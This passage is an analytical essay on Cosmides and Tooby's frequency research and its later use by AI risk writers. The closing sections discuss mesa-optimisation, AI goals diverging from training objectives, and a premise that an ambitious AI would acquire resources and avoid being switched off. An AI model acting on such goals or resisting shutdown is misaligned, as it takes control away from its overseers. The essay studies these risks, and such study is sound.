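The remaining experiments tested which elements of the count version mattered, and the form of the final question had a large effect. When Cosmides and Tooby changed the question in the clarified percentage version from the chance that one person is ill to how many of the people who test positive are ill, the share of correct answers rose from 36% to 64%. The same change raised it from 40% to 60% in the version that mentioned the lottery. Asking about one person in a problem that otherwise used only counts lowered it from 76% to 56%. The evolutionary argument does not easily explain this drop, since these students had all the counts they needed.

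The following table gives the share of students who answered correctly. It combines nine groups and leaves out those that saw the original wording, the grid, the extra questions, or both counts and percentages.

| Answer requested | Figures as counts | Figures as percentages |
|---|---|---|
| How many people, as "__ out of __" | 73.3% (75 students) | 58.7% (75 students) |
| The chance for one person, as a percentage | 56% (25 students) | 38% (50 students) |

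Presenting the information as counts helped in both rows of the table, and asking about many people helped in both columns. An analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two changes made together, showed that each change had an effect and that neither effect depended on the other change. Changing the question had a slightly larger effect.

The problems in the percentages column were not stated entirely in percentages. Every version gave the base rate as 1/1000 and used the same sentence about ill people testing positive, so the main difference between the columns is whether students read "5%" or "50 out of every 1,000" for the false positives. Cosmides and Tooby avoided writing the base rate as 0.1% because they thought it would cause arithmetic mistakes and bias the experiment in their favour. As a result, their estimate of how much percentages hurt performance is probably too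 low.

Cosmides and Tooby also expected that giving students a definite number of people to think about would help, but it did not. Correct answers fell from 60% to 52% when "1,000" was added to the description of the random sample in a percentage version, and from 76% to 68% when it was removed from a version with counts. Both differences are small enough to be chance. They conclude that students picture a group of people if the figures or the question lead them to, and that telling them to imagine one adds nothing. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

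The table divides the paper's best-known comparison, between 12% for the Harvard wording and about three quarters for the versions with counts, into three steps. Clarifying the wording, while keeping the percentages and the question about one person, raised performance by 26 points, from 12% to 38%. Asking about many people added 21 points, and giving the figures as counts added 15. Cosmides and Tooby write that clarifying the problem improved performance only "slightly", but it was the largest of the three steps and produced about two fifths of the total improvement without any use of frequencies.

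Later summaries tend to omit this. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology gives the results as 12–36% for the single-event format and 76–92% for the frequency format, leaving out the groups that had one element of each and scored between 52% and 64%. In their review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, Johnson and Tubau (2015) compare the 18% at Harvard with the 72% from one of the Stanford groups and call the two problems formally analogous. The problems are mathematically equivalent, but the comparison mixes the effect of frequencies with the effects of clearer wording and different participants.

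### How far to trust the numbers

In a group of 25, each student accounts for 4 percentage points, so the 16-point difference between students who drew on the grid and those who only looked at it amounts to four students. When Cosmides and Tooby repeated identical versions of the problem, the scores differed by 8 points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 92% rate among students who drew on the grid runs from about 75% to 98%, so the true rate could be close to the rate for counts without a grid.

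Cosmides and Tooby dealt with this by pooling groups, often from different experiments, and comparing the totals. This gives more precise figures but assumes the groups are alike. The p values they report match one-tailed tests. A p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one found if the wording had no effect. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, so its p value is half that of the more usual two-tailed test. For the harm done by redundant percentages (76% against 60%), they report Z = 1.71 and p = .04, but a two-tailed test gives about .09. The advantage of drawing on the grid (Z = 1.73) and the drop from 76% to 56% when the question was about one person (Z = 1.77) are also not significant at the conventional .05 level on a two-tailed test.

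One-tailed tests are defensible here because the hypothesis predicted the direction of these differences. The main results would also be significant on two-tailed tests. The difference between 12% and 76% has a Z of 5.25, and the effect of the question, pooled over three pairs of versions, has a Z of 3.32. The smaller comparisons are doubtful, especially those that would show performance rising step by step as a problem gets more frequency elements, as the third prediction requires.

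Some of the scores depend on how one marks the answers. Two of the 23 students counted as correct on the grid had apparently forgotten that the ill person tests positive. They wrote "1 out of 5" because they had filled in five healthy people, but the same answer is acceptable from someone who rounds 4.95 down to 4 and adds the ill person. Cosmides and Tooby report in a footnote that strict scoring would lower the 92% to 84%. They preferred to mark only the final answer, as most researchers in the field do.

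The same accident could happen in the other versions. Someone who compared the 1 ill person with the 50 false positives would write "1 out of 50", which is 2% and counts as correct. Cosmides and Tooby could check for this mistake only in the groups that answered the four extra questions, and they found nobody there who had made it. The number of lucky answers is probably small, but the problem would have been a better test if its figures had not allowed a wrong method to produce an answer that counted as correct.

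Cosmides and Tooby did not always choose the scoring that most favoured their hypothesis. In the clarified percentage version with the lottery, five students wrote ".02" in front of a printed percent sign. Marking all five wrong gives 28% correct, and marking them all right gives 48%. Three of the five had written 1/50 in their calculations and had evidently missed the sign, so Cosmides and Tooby gave credit to those three and used 40% in their later comparisons. Using 28% would have made the advantage of frequencies look larger.

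A more serious limit is that all 425 students worked on the same problem, with nearly the same numbers. A mind that follows Bayes' rule should also give the right answer when the base rate changes or when the test misses some people with the disease. In every clarified version the test detected everyone with the disease, so students never had to divide sick people into those who test positive and those who don't. The experiments therefore tested the fourth prediction, that answers to frequency problems will satisfy Bayes' rule, on only one easy case. According to Johnson and Tubau, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found success rates near 50% when they gave people counts in a variety of problems, against 16% for probabilities. This is also a large improvement, but 50% is well below the 76% and 92% that Cosmides and Tooby found.

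Johnson and Tubau also point out that the number of events a question is about (one person or many) is independent of the form of the answer (a percentage or a pair of whole numbers). Cosmides and Tooby always changed both at once. Students who judged one person filled in a percentage, students who judged many people filled in "__ out of __", and none of the 17 groups had either of the other combinations. Cosmides and Tooby did rule out one simple explanation, that students worked out the right count and then made a mistake in converting it to a percentage, because misplaced decimal points were rare. But the two blanks are also a hint, since they show students that the answer has a part and a whole and that they need to find both. The larger of the two effects in the table could therefore come from the form of the blanks rather than from any difficulty with single events.

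## Whether other biases disappear when people are asked for frequencies

The Stanford students all worked on one problem, so to argue that frequencies help more widely, Cosmides and Tooby cited other researchers' experiments on two well-known errors, the conjunction fallacy and overconfidence. They wrote that the conjunction fallacy "virtually disappears" when people judge frequencies instead of single events, and that overconfidence disappears too. If they were right, some of the best evidence for the heuristics and biases programme would depend on how the experimenters worded their questions.

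### The Linda problem

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1983 with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Between 80% and 90% ranked the second statement above the first.

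This breaks a rule of probability. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist).

The last term cannot be negative, so "bank teller" must be at least as probable as "bank teller and feminist". In the medical diagnosis problem, people could defend a strange answer by choosing a different prior, but no prior can justify rating "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

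Tversky and Kahneman also found that fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when asked for frequencies. In a problem about the health and age of men in British Columbia, 58% of people made the error when they judged probabilities for one man, but only 25% did when they judged how many of 100 men fitted each description. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler used the same method on the Linda problem and others, asking how many of 100 people like Linda each statement applied to. According to Cosmides and Tooby, 70–80% of people in his experiments made the error in the single-event version, and 70–80% avoided it in the frequency version.

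Later results varied more. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, compared Fiedler's experiments with others by Reeves and Lockhart and by Jones and colleagues, and added experiments of their own. The table shows the share of people who broke the conjunction rule.

| Experiment | Probability version | Frequency version |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1983), health survey | 58% | 25% |
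| Fiedler (1988), seven problems | 73% | 23% |
| Reeves and Lockhart (1993), several problems | 59% | 35% |
| Jones and colleagues (1995), two problems | 85% | 81% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer, Linda | 88% | 13% |

Reeves and Lockhart gave people frequencies but still asked for a probability, which may be why the error fell less. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not tell whether Jones and colleagues had asked for counts or percentages.

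Most of these comparisons also changed how people answered. In the Linda problem, people usually rank the probabilities but estimate the frequencies as numbers. Hertwig and Valerie Chase had found that people who estimate probabilities break the rule less often than people who rank them, by about 30 percentage points. The usual probability and frequency versions differ by about 70 points, so a little under half of that difference may have nothing to do with frequencies.

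### What people take "probable" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute much of the remaining difference to the word "probability". They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. If the question is about mathematical probability, Linda's description is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule says that she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. So people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible" or "credible". If "probable" means "credible", ranking the feminist bank teller higher is not a mistake.

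To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke limited German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations had a mathematical meaning, and 15 of the students had broken the rule. Another 20 students did the same for "frequency". All but one of their 55 explanations had to do with numbers, and none of these students broke the rule.

Tversky and Kahneman thought instead that mentioning a definite number of people helps readers see that one group includes the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer therefore removed the number from the frequency version and described a single woman, but only 16% of people made the error. When they described a group of 200 women and asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67% made it. This is good evidence that the definite number matters little. But it doesn't show that the word "probability"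 was responsible, because in the last version they also asked about one person and left out the "of 200" answer blank. The frequentist hypothesis also predicts this result.

Another of their experiments distinguishes better between the two explanations. Students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, which gave the description a purpose and made it pointless to repeat the same ranking when asked about probability. Of these students, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those not asked about typicality. Among students who thought aloud, the figures were 27% and 82%. The students saw no frequencies and judged a single woman, so the frequentist hypothesis does not explain why the typicality question reduced errors. However, some students had poor reasons for their answers. Of the 16 who thought aloud and ranked the feminist bank teller last, only five mentioned that one group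 includes the other, while seven thought that a feminist could not be a bank teller.

The meaning of "probable" can't explain the whole error either. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. That bet never wins when a bet on "bank teller" would lose, and it loses whenever Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that 20% to 50% of people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". But 57% of people still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the bank teller statement.

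If the explanation from meaning is even partly right, it supports Gigerenzer's complaint that psychologists mistook sensible answers for errors. It gives less support to the frequentist hypothesis. People may do better with "how many" simply because it is a clearer question than "how probable", and it could be clearer without any mechanism that evolved to handle frequencies. Cosmides and Tooby mention in a footnote that people may hear a question about a single event as one about the weight of evidence, but do not discuss how this would affect their argument.

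### When people see only one statement

In most of these experiments, people saw both statements and could notice that one group was part of the other. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1996 that counts make this easier to notice but do not stop people from judging by resemblance. They asked one group of students to estimate how many women like Linda were bank tellers, and another to estimate how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave a higher average estimate. A third group saw both descriptions, and most of its members estimated no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

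Ralph Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean the two groups added together, just as "friends and colleagues" can in a sentence about party guests. He ran his own version in Munich with groups of 30 students. On average, they estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When the second phrase became "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate was 125. This suggests that the ambiguous "and" caused the higher estimate. Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning he intended.

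Hertwig and Kahneman then worked together to resolve their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) calls this an adversarial collaboration. The two sides agreed on the experiments in advance, and Mellers collected the data. Both expected the "who are" wording to remove the conjunction effect, but they disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig thought this wording was clear enough to remove the effect too, while Kahneman thought people would still compare Linda with a stereotype.

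Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, they also judged an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. Hertwig proposed a second experiment with no fillers, and Kahneman proposed a third with five fillers, in which people had to rank the categories before estimating. The groups in the three experiments averaged 108, 96 and 40 people, respectively. The table gives the average estimates.

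| Description | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Hertwig's prediction for "and are" failed in the first and third experiments and succeeded in the second. Both men were wrong about "who are" in the first experiment. Nobody had expected a question about teachers to make such a difference. The results differed for a second character, a rebellious artist's son named James. People showed no conjunction effect for "Republicans and artists" in the first experiment but did in the other two.

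Kahneman argued that a filler invites people to compare categories, which brings stereotypes to mind, whereas people read a single phrase more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to 100, although nobody had told them to. They seem to have divided the 100 people between the two categories, as if everyone like Linda had to be one or the other. Both men offered their explanations after seeing the results. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override the heuristic.

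Hertwig also questioned whether comparing separate groups is a fair test of consistency, since no individual contradicts himself. He cited Michael Birnbaum, who used this kind of design and found that 9 got higher size ratings than 221. The warning makes sense for ratings, because people who rate the size of 9 may have only small numbers in mind. It applies less here, because everyone estimated a number out of 100. There can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, so if people estimated an average of 40 feminist bank tellers and 25 bank tellers, at least one of those averages was wrong.

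Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the 2001 study online with 1,032 people. They left out the fillers, as in the experiment that had favoured Hertwig. People estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, 18.8 were bank tellers "and" feminists, and 19.6 were bank tellers "and are" feminists. The effect for Linda survived in conditions that had removed it in 2001, and the clearer wording, "and are", made no difference. There was no effect for James with either wording. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2001 study and records the outcome as mixed.

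The new sample was much larger, so its result for Linda deserves more weight than the small difference between "and" and "and are" found in 2001. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect did not appear for James because his description fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist. Participants estimated that 36 of 100 people like James were artists and that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. The explanation is plausible, although the comparison was made after the fact. If correct, it would mean that a detail inflates people's counts only when it fits the description very well. Outside the laboratory, people often hear one detailed story with no simpler version beside it, and Yudkowsky later used the fallacy to warn against detailed forecasts.

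### Confidence in one answer and in fifty

Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking a series of questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. People choose an answer and state how confident they are in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. If only 70% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. In 1982, Baruch Fischhoff reviewed attempts to correct overconfidence and found that rewards, clearer instructions and warnings had achieved little.

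In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed that people answer such questions using cues whose reliability they have learned from experience. Suppose the question is which of two West German cities is larger, and only one has a football team in the top division. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, the one with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this frequency will be 91% confident in choosing that city, and will be right 91% of the time if the pairs are a random sample.

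Quiz writers do not choose pairs at random. If a quiz has 20 such pairs, and the writer included ten of them because the smaller city has the team, the same person is still 91% confident each time but gets only ten right. That person seems overconfident by 41 points despite having learned nothing false about German cities. According to Cosmides and Tooby, Gigerenzer and colleagues could produce accurate judgments by choosing questions at random, overestimates by choosing hard ones and underestimates by choosing easy ones.

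In Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory, people estimate how many of the last 50 questions they answered correctly by recalling how they did in similar tests, instead of thinking about cities. If those tests were also full of tricky questions, their estimate will be about right, even though they were too confident in each answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this difference between confidence and estimated frequency the confidence-frequency effect, and report two experiments that support it. But by the same theory, someone used to tricky tests would underestimate their score on a random sample of questions, so asking for a frequency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

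Overconfidence can therefore disappear either when people are asked for a frequency or when the questions are representative. In the second case, people can be accurate even when they give a percentage for a single answer. This fits the idea that the mind stores frequencies, because the theory derives both kinds of judgment from experienced frequencies. It fits less well with the idea that people have trouble producing single-event probabilities.

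The error also may not have gone when someone is overconfident about each answer but accurate about the total. The number of answers you should expect to get right is the sum of your probabilities for each one. If you are on average 80% sure of 50 answers, you should expect to get 40 right. If you estimate 33 instead, a bettor could profit from you as in the example of rain and snow. They could sell you, for $40 in total, a bet on each answer that pays $1 if the answer is right, then buy back the whole set for $33.

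Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mismatch between confidence and frequency does not violate any frequentist theory of probability. They are right, but if probabilities are degrees of belief, your confidence in each answer and your estimate of how many are correct contradict each other. And if you have to act on one answer, your confidence in that answer is what matters. You can correct for this by asking how often you have been right about similar questions and lowering your confidence to match.

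### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, claimed more generally that most so-called errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accused him of attacking a caricature of their work. Gigerenzer replied in the same journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, and they answered in a postscript.

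Gigerenzer argued that since statisticians disagree about whether a single event has a probability, psychologists can't call people's answers about single events wrong. Kahneman and Tversky replied that only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, from 1974, concerned such probabilities. In one of the others, an arbitrary number influenced people's estimates of how many African nations were in the United Nations. Anyone can check those estimates against the facts, so Gigerenzer's objection does not apply to them. He had a better case against the conjunction rule, which he called a narrow norm because psychologists applied it without regard to content or context.

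Cosmides and Tooby also disagreed with Kahneman and Tversky about how well people judge frequencies. Cosmides and Tooby cite research by Hasher, Zacks and others which found that people record how often things happen without trying to, and that seven- and eight-year-olds do this as well as adults. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that people and other animals are often impressively accurate, but they had shown in 1973 that people overestimate the frequency of things that come easily to mind. In one of their problems, people estimated how many seven-letter words in a few pages of a novel end in "ing" and how many have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave higher estimates for words ending in "ing", which are easier to think of, even though all of those words also have "n" as the sixth letter.

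When Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the two questions to separate groups, the average estimates were 425 for "ing" and 212 for "n". A group that saw both questions averaged 282 for "ing" and 457 for "n", and only 26% of its members contradicted themselves. Seeing both questions made people more consistent, as it had with Linda, but not accurate, because both estimates still depended on which words they could think of.

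Gigerenzer had claimed that people stop neglecting base rates if they draw the cases at random themselves. Kahneman and Tversky cited several studies in which people drew random samples and still gave base rates too little weight. Even in Gigerenzer's own experiment, the answers differed from Bayes' rule by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, always in the direction that representativeness predicts. These errors were much smaller than those in Kahneman and Tversky's original study, which suggests that drawing the cases reduced the neglect but did not remove it.

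An experiment by Gluck and Bower is harder to explain under the frequentist hypothesis. People diagnosed 250 patients from their symptoms, and learned after each guess whether the patient had a rare disease or one that was three times as common. They then estimated how often patients with a particular symptom had the rare disease, and answered as if the two diseases were equally common. They had seen the cases one by one and were asked for a frequency, so under the hypothesis they should have taken the base rates into account. A possible defence is that each patient had some combination of four symptoms, and people may not have kept a separate count for each symptom. But Cosmides and Tooby claimed that one advantage of storing frequencies is that people can regroup remembered cases to answer a new question.

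Cosmides and Tooby had cited a study that suggested the opposite. McCauley and Stitt asked people what percentage of Germans were efficient and what percentage of all people were, and asked the same about other traits. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what some of the answers should be, given the others, and the results correlated .91 with the answers people gave. People were clearly not ignoring base rates. But a correlation measures only whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, and it would be perfect even if every answer were half what it should be.

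Gigerenzer also complained that terms like "representativeness" are so vague that they can explain almost any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured. They had asked one group to rank occupations or fields of study by how well a person resembled the stereotype, and another to rank them by probability, and the two rankings were nearly identical. This is a good reply to the charge that the term has no content, but it doesn't show when people will rely on resemblance. This gap mattered in the later adversarial collaboration, where neither Kahneman's theory nor Hertwig's had predicted the effect of the fillers.

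By 1999 Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves had warned against concluding that frequency judgments are always accurate. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dale Griffin summarized the research as showing that frequencies sometimes help, sometimes harm and often change little. Asking for a count greatly reduces the conjunction fallacy when people can see both categories, and it can correct overconfidence when they know how they did on similar tests. In both cases they already have the information they need, and the question prompts them to use it. But when people base their count on a stereotype or on whatever is easiest to remember, asking for a frequency doesn't remove the source of the error.

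## The account of evolved goals that AI risk writers adopted

The AI risk writers relied less on this research than on an earlier book chapter by Tooby and Cosmides, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which has little to do with probability. In it, they attacked what they called the Standard Social Science Model, the view that the mind begins as a general-purpose learning device and gets its contents from culture. They argued that the mind instead consists of many specialised mechanisms that evolved in the ancestral environment. They later applied this account to reasoning under uncertainty in their frequentist hypothesis, but the account also has implications for what people want.

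### Executing adaptations

Engineers build machines for many purposes, but complex adaptations all serve the reproduction of the organism or its relatives. This is why, as Tooby and Cosmides point out, no wild horse is born with a saddle-shaped hump and a luggage rack.

Tooby and Cosmides conclude that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". In their account, selection affected which mechanisms an animal's ancestors passed on, and those mechanisms now control what the animal does. Selection cannot adjust the animal's behaviour to the particular situation it is in, so they think it is a mistake to conclude that organisms are trying to reproduce as much as possible.

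The two views lead to different questions. If Susan salts her eggs, someone who sees her as a fitness-maximiser will ask how the salt helps her have more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism suited people's need for salt and their chances of finding it in the Pleistocene. The answer to their question may explain Susan's behaviour even if the salt is bad for her.

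Some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, but Tooby and Cosmides expect these to be things like staying warm or protecting one's infant. They add that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. This is plausible for animals, which cannot sense whether a particular meal will eventually add a grandchild, but less plausible for every possible computer. Even a person can decide to have as many children as possible and plan accordingly. The arguments about AI require only the weaker claim that evolution did not give people this goal.

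Yudkowsky took the sentence about adaptation-executers as the theme of a 2007 LessWrong post, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which cites the chapter. His main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, so those who liked sweet and fatty foods tended to leave more descendants, and over thousands of generations the liking spread to nearly everyone. The mechanism that spread was a molecular sensor on the tongue, connected to circuitry that makes people want more of whatever they have just eaten. The sensor detects sugar but does not detect whether the person needs more calories or will leave more descendants.

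The environment then changed much faster than the sensor could. A scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything a forager ate, and bread lacks nutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply. The mechanism still works as it did, but now it leads people to eat in ways that harm them. Yudkowsky and Grognor point out in *Adaptation Executors*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

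Yudkowsky then claims that people who eat too much chocolate get fat, go on fewer dates and have fewer children. He gives no evidence for the effects on dating and children, and much of the harm from overeating comes after people have had their children. Contraception is a better example. The desire for sex evolved because it led to offspring, and people now satisfy it while deliberately preventing offspring.

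Contraception also helps to answer an objection to the distinction. A chess program only executes instructions, but it is still natural to describe it as trying to win, since the instructions are how it tries. Perhaps organisms likewise maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations, and merely have false expectations in unfamiliar environments. This could explain why someone eats too much sugar, but not why someone takes a contraceptive pill, because that person knows it prevents pregnancy and takes it for that reason. A chess program that chose a move because it knew the move would lose the game would likewise not be trying to win.

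### Why people share their complex adaptations

The chapter's other influential claim is that complex adaptations must be nearly the same in every member of a species. An eye depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If the parents had eyes of different designs, their child would get a random mixture of parts from both. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to building an engine from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts, and such an engine would not run. Variation can persist where it doesn't interfere with how the parts fit together, just as the parts of an engine can be any colour. Tooby and Cosmides apply the same reasoning to the mind, and call the result the psychic unity of humankind.

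In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky explains how the uniformity comes about. Suppose gene B is useful only to individuals who also have gene A. If a share p of the population has gene A, and gene B gives those individuals an advantage of s, then the average advantage of gene B is

p × s.

Gene B, which depends on gene A, gives almost no advantage while gene A is rare, so it tends to spread only once gene A is common. A gene that depends on both tends to spread only once both are common. Yudkowsky also imagines an adaptation that requires six genes, each at a frequency of 10%. The chance of having all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, so selection would hardly ever act on the complete adaptation.

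The one-in-a-million figure assumes that 10% of individuals have each gene. If instead 10% of the copies in the gene pool are of the right kind, and one copy is enough, then 19% of individuals have each gene, because everyone carries two copies. About 1 in 21,000 would then have all six, which is still far too rare to change the conclusion.

Yudkowsky writes that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in a sexually reproducing species, except for differences between the sexes. This is too strong, as commenters on the post pointed out. If 20% of the population has gene A, a gene B that helps only alongside it already has a fifth of its full advantage and can spread, as long as it does no harm without gene A. Some genetic variants are useful only while they are rare, so selection keeps them in the population without making them universal. Organisms with similar genes can also develop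 differently in different environments. Tooby and Cosmides were more careful, writing of near uniformity and allowing for "thin films" of variation on top of the shared design.

Kaj Sotala described a further challenge, from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, in another LessWrong post, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010). They accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations since leaving the ancestral environment, but argue that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Their argument is compatible with much of the original claim. In his summary of the field, the philosopher David Buller explains that evolutionary psychologists allow that people differ and inherit some of the differences, but deny that these are likely to be differences in which complex mechanisms people have.

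The exceptions matter little to the argument about AI. Even if people inherit quite different tempers, nearly all of them have whatever machinery produces anger, and an AI might lack it entirely.

### Why an AI need not share human motives

Yudkowsky was interested in this difference well before the LessWrong posts. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a 2001 work on how to design a benevolent AI, he analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from that of humans.

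In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007, Yudkowsky placed the study of intelligence within Tooby and Cosmides's Integrated Causal Model, their alternative to the Standard Social Science Model. He used it mainly to support the claim that intelligence depends on many specialised processes working together and not on a single principle. The framework also suggested that an AI might have a very different set of processes.

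The connection with motives is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He cites Tooby and Cosmides for the psychic unity of humankind and uses it to explain why people anthropomorphize so readily. People predict what others will do partly by imagining what they would do themselves. This works because other people have nearly the same brain, so there is no reason to expect it to work for a mind with a different origin.

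*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* makes the same argument, but does not name Tooby and Cosmides. Yudkowsky refers to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known culture, such as telling stories, keeping secrets and being sexually jealous. People everywhere also seem to show joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions. These traits are so familiar that we easily mistake them for features of intelligence in general. Yudkowsky's example is the film AI that stays calm until stress makes it angry, and its face then shows the human expression for anger. Both the emotion and the expression depend on complex neural wiring, which the scriptwriters give the AI without explaining how it got there.

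This is a good argument against assuming that any sufficiently intelligent system will have human feelings, but it doesn't show that an AI will lack them. Humans got their motives through evolution, but there could be other ways to acquire something similar. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and a system that learns to predict what angry or generous people write might also learn to act like them. How far such imitation goes and whether it would hold up in new situations depend on training, and can't be worked out from human evolution.

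The argument also implies that an AI need not inherit the human desire for status or revenge, any more than human kindness. Concluding that an AI without human motives would be dangerous requires a further premise, such as that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

### How an optimiser can produce agents with other goals

The other argument is about optimisation. Natural selection favours organisms by a single criterion, reproductive success, but it produced humans, who care about many things and hardly ever about reproductive success itself. Training an AI also favours systems by a criterion, which its developers choose, and the resulting system might likewise pursue something else.

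Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* is entirely about evolution and people. It does not apply the point to AI, but it supplies the distinction on which the later argument depends, between the purpose for which something was made and how it works. In his example, a screwdriver exists because a designer imagined it turning a screw, but the screwdriver does not contain that purpose and will not change shape to fit a different kind of screw. To find out what the tool will do, one has to look at how it is made, and the designer's purpose is only a clue.

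He gave more evidence for the same distinction in *Evolutionary Psychology*, another post from November 2007. It describes a 1989 Canadian study that Yudkowsky took from Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal*. Adults imagined the deaths of children of various ages and judged which would cause parents the most grief. The grief they predicted rose with the child's age until shortly before adolescence and then fell. Predicted grief correlated .64 with the number of offspring that Canadians of each age could still expect to have, but .92 with the same figure for the !Kung, a foraging people in southern Africa.

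Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that grief evolved to fit the ancestral pattern, and that grieving parents are not calculating anything about reproduction. He is surely right about the lack of calculation. But the evolutionary claim rests on imagined deaths and on the similarity of two curves that both rise in childhood and later fall. Many things about children change with age in that way, so even a correlation of .92 is weaker evidence than it looks.

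Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned the argument about optimisation into a theory of machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training process the base optimiser, which searches for a system that scores well on the base objective, such as winning a game. Sometimes the system it finds will itself search for actions that achieve some goal. They call such a system a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. The two objectives may lead to the same behaviour during training and to different behaviour afterwards. Their example is evolution, which selects for fitness but produced humans, who pursue goals of their own and may decide not to have children.

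This theory requires more than adaptation-executers. A taste bud executes an adaptation without pursuing a goal. A plant that grows towards the light also executes an adaptation, and a lamp left on beside it can at worst make it grow the wrong way. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that can plan, because a planner will find new and effective ways to achieve the wrong goal.

In *Willpower, Human and Machine* (2022), Scott Alexander describes how evolution produced such planners. At first it built in fixed behaviours, like growing towards light. As animals became more complicated, it gave them drives such as hunger, and they found ways to satisfy those drives in their own circumstances. For example, people didn't evolve a specific behaviour of opening a fridge to get a slice of Swiss cheese, but they get hungry and can work out how to get food.

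In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, return to the taste for sweet things. People whose ancestors needed energy now make sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted this from the criterion of selection alone. They think developers are in a similar position, knowing what they are training an AI to do but not what it will end up wanting. They go much further than Hubinger and colleagues, who described a risk and the conditions that might make it more or less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to produce a serious mismatch between what an AI is trained to do and what it ends up wanting.

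### Natural selection and gradient training

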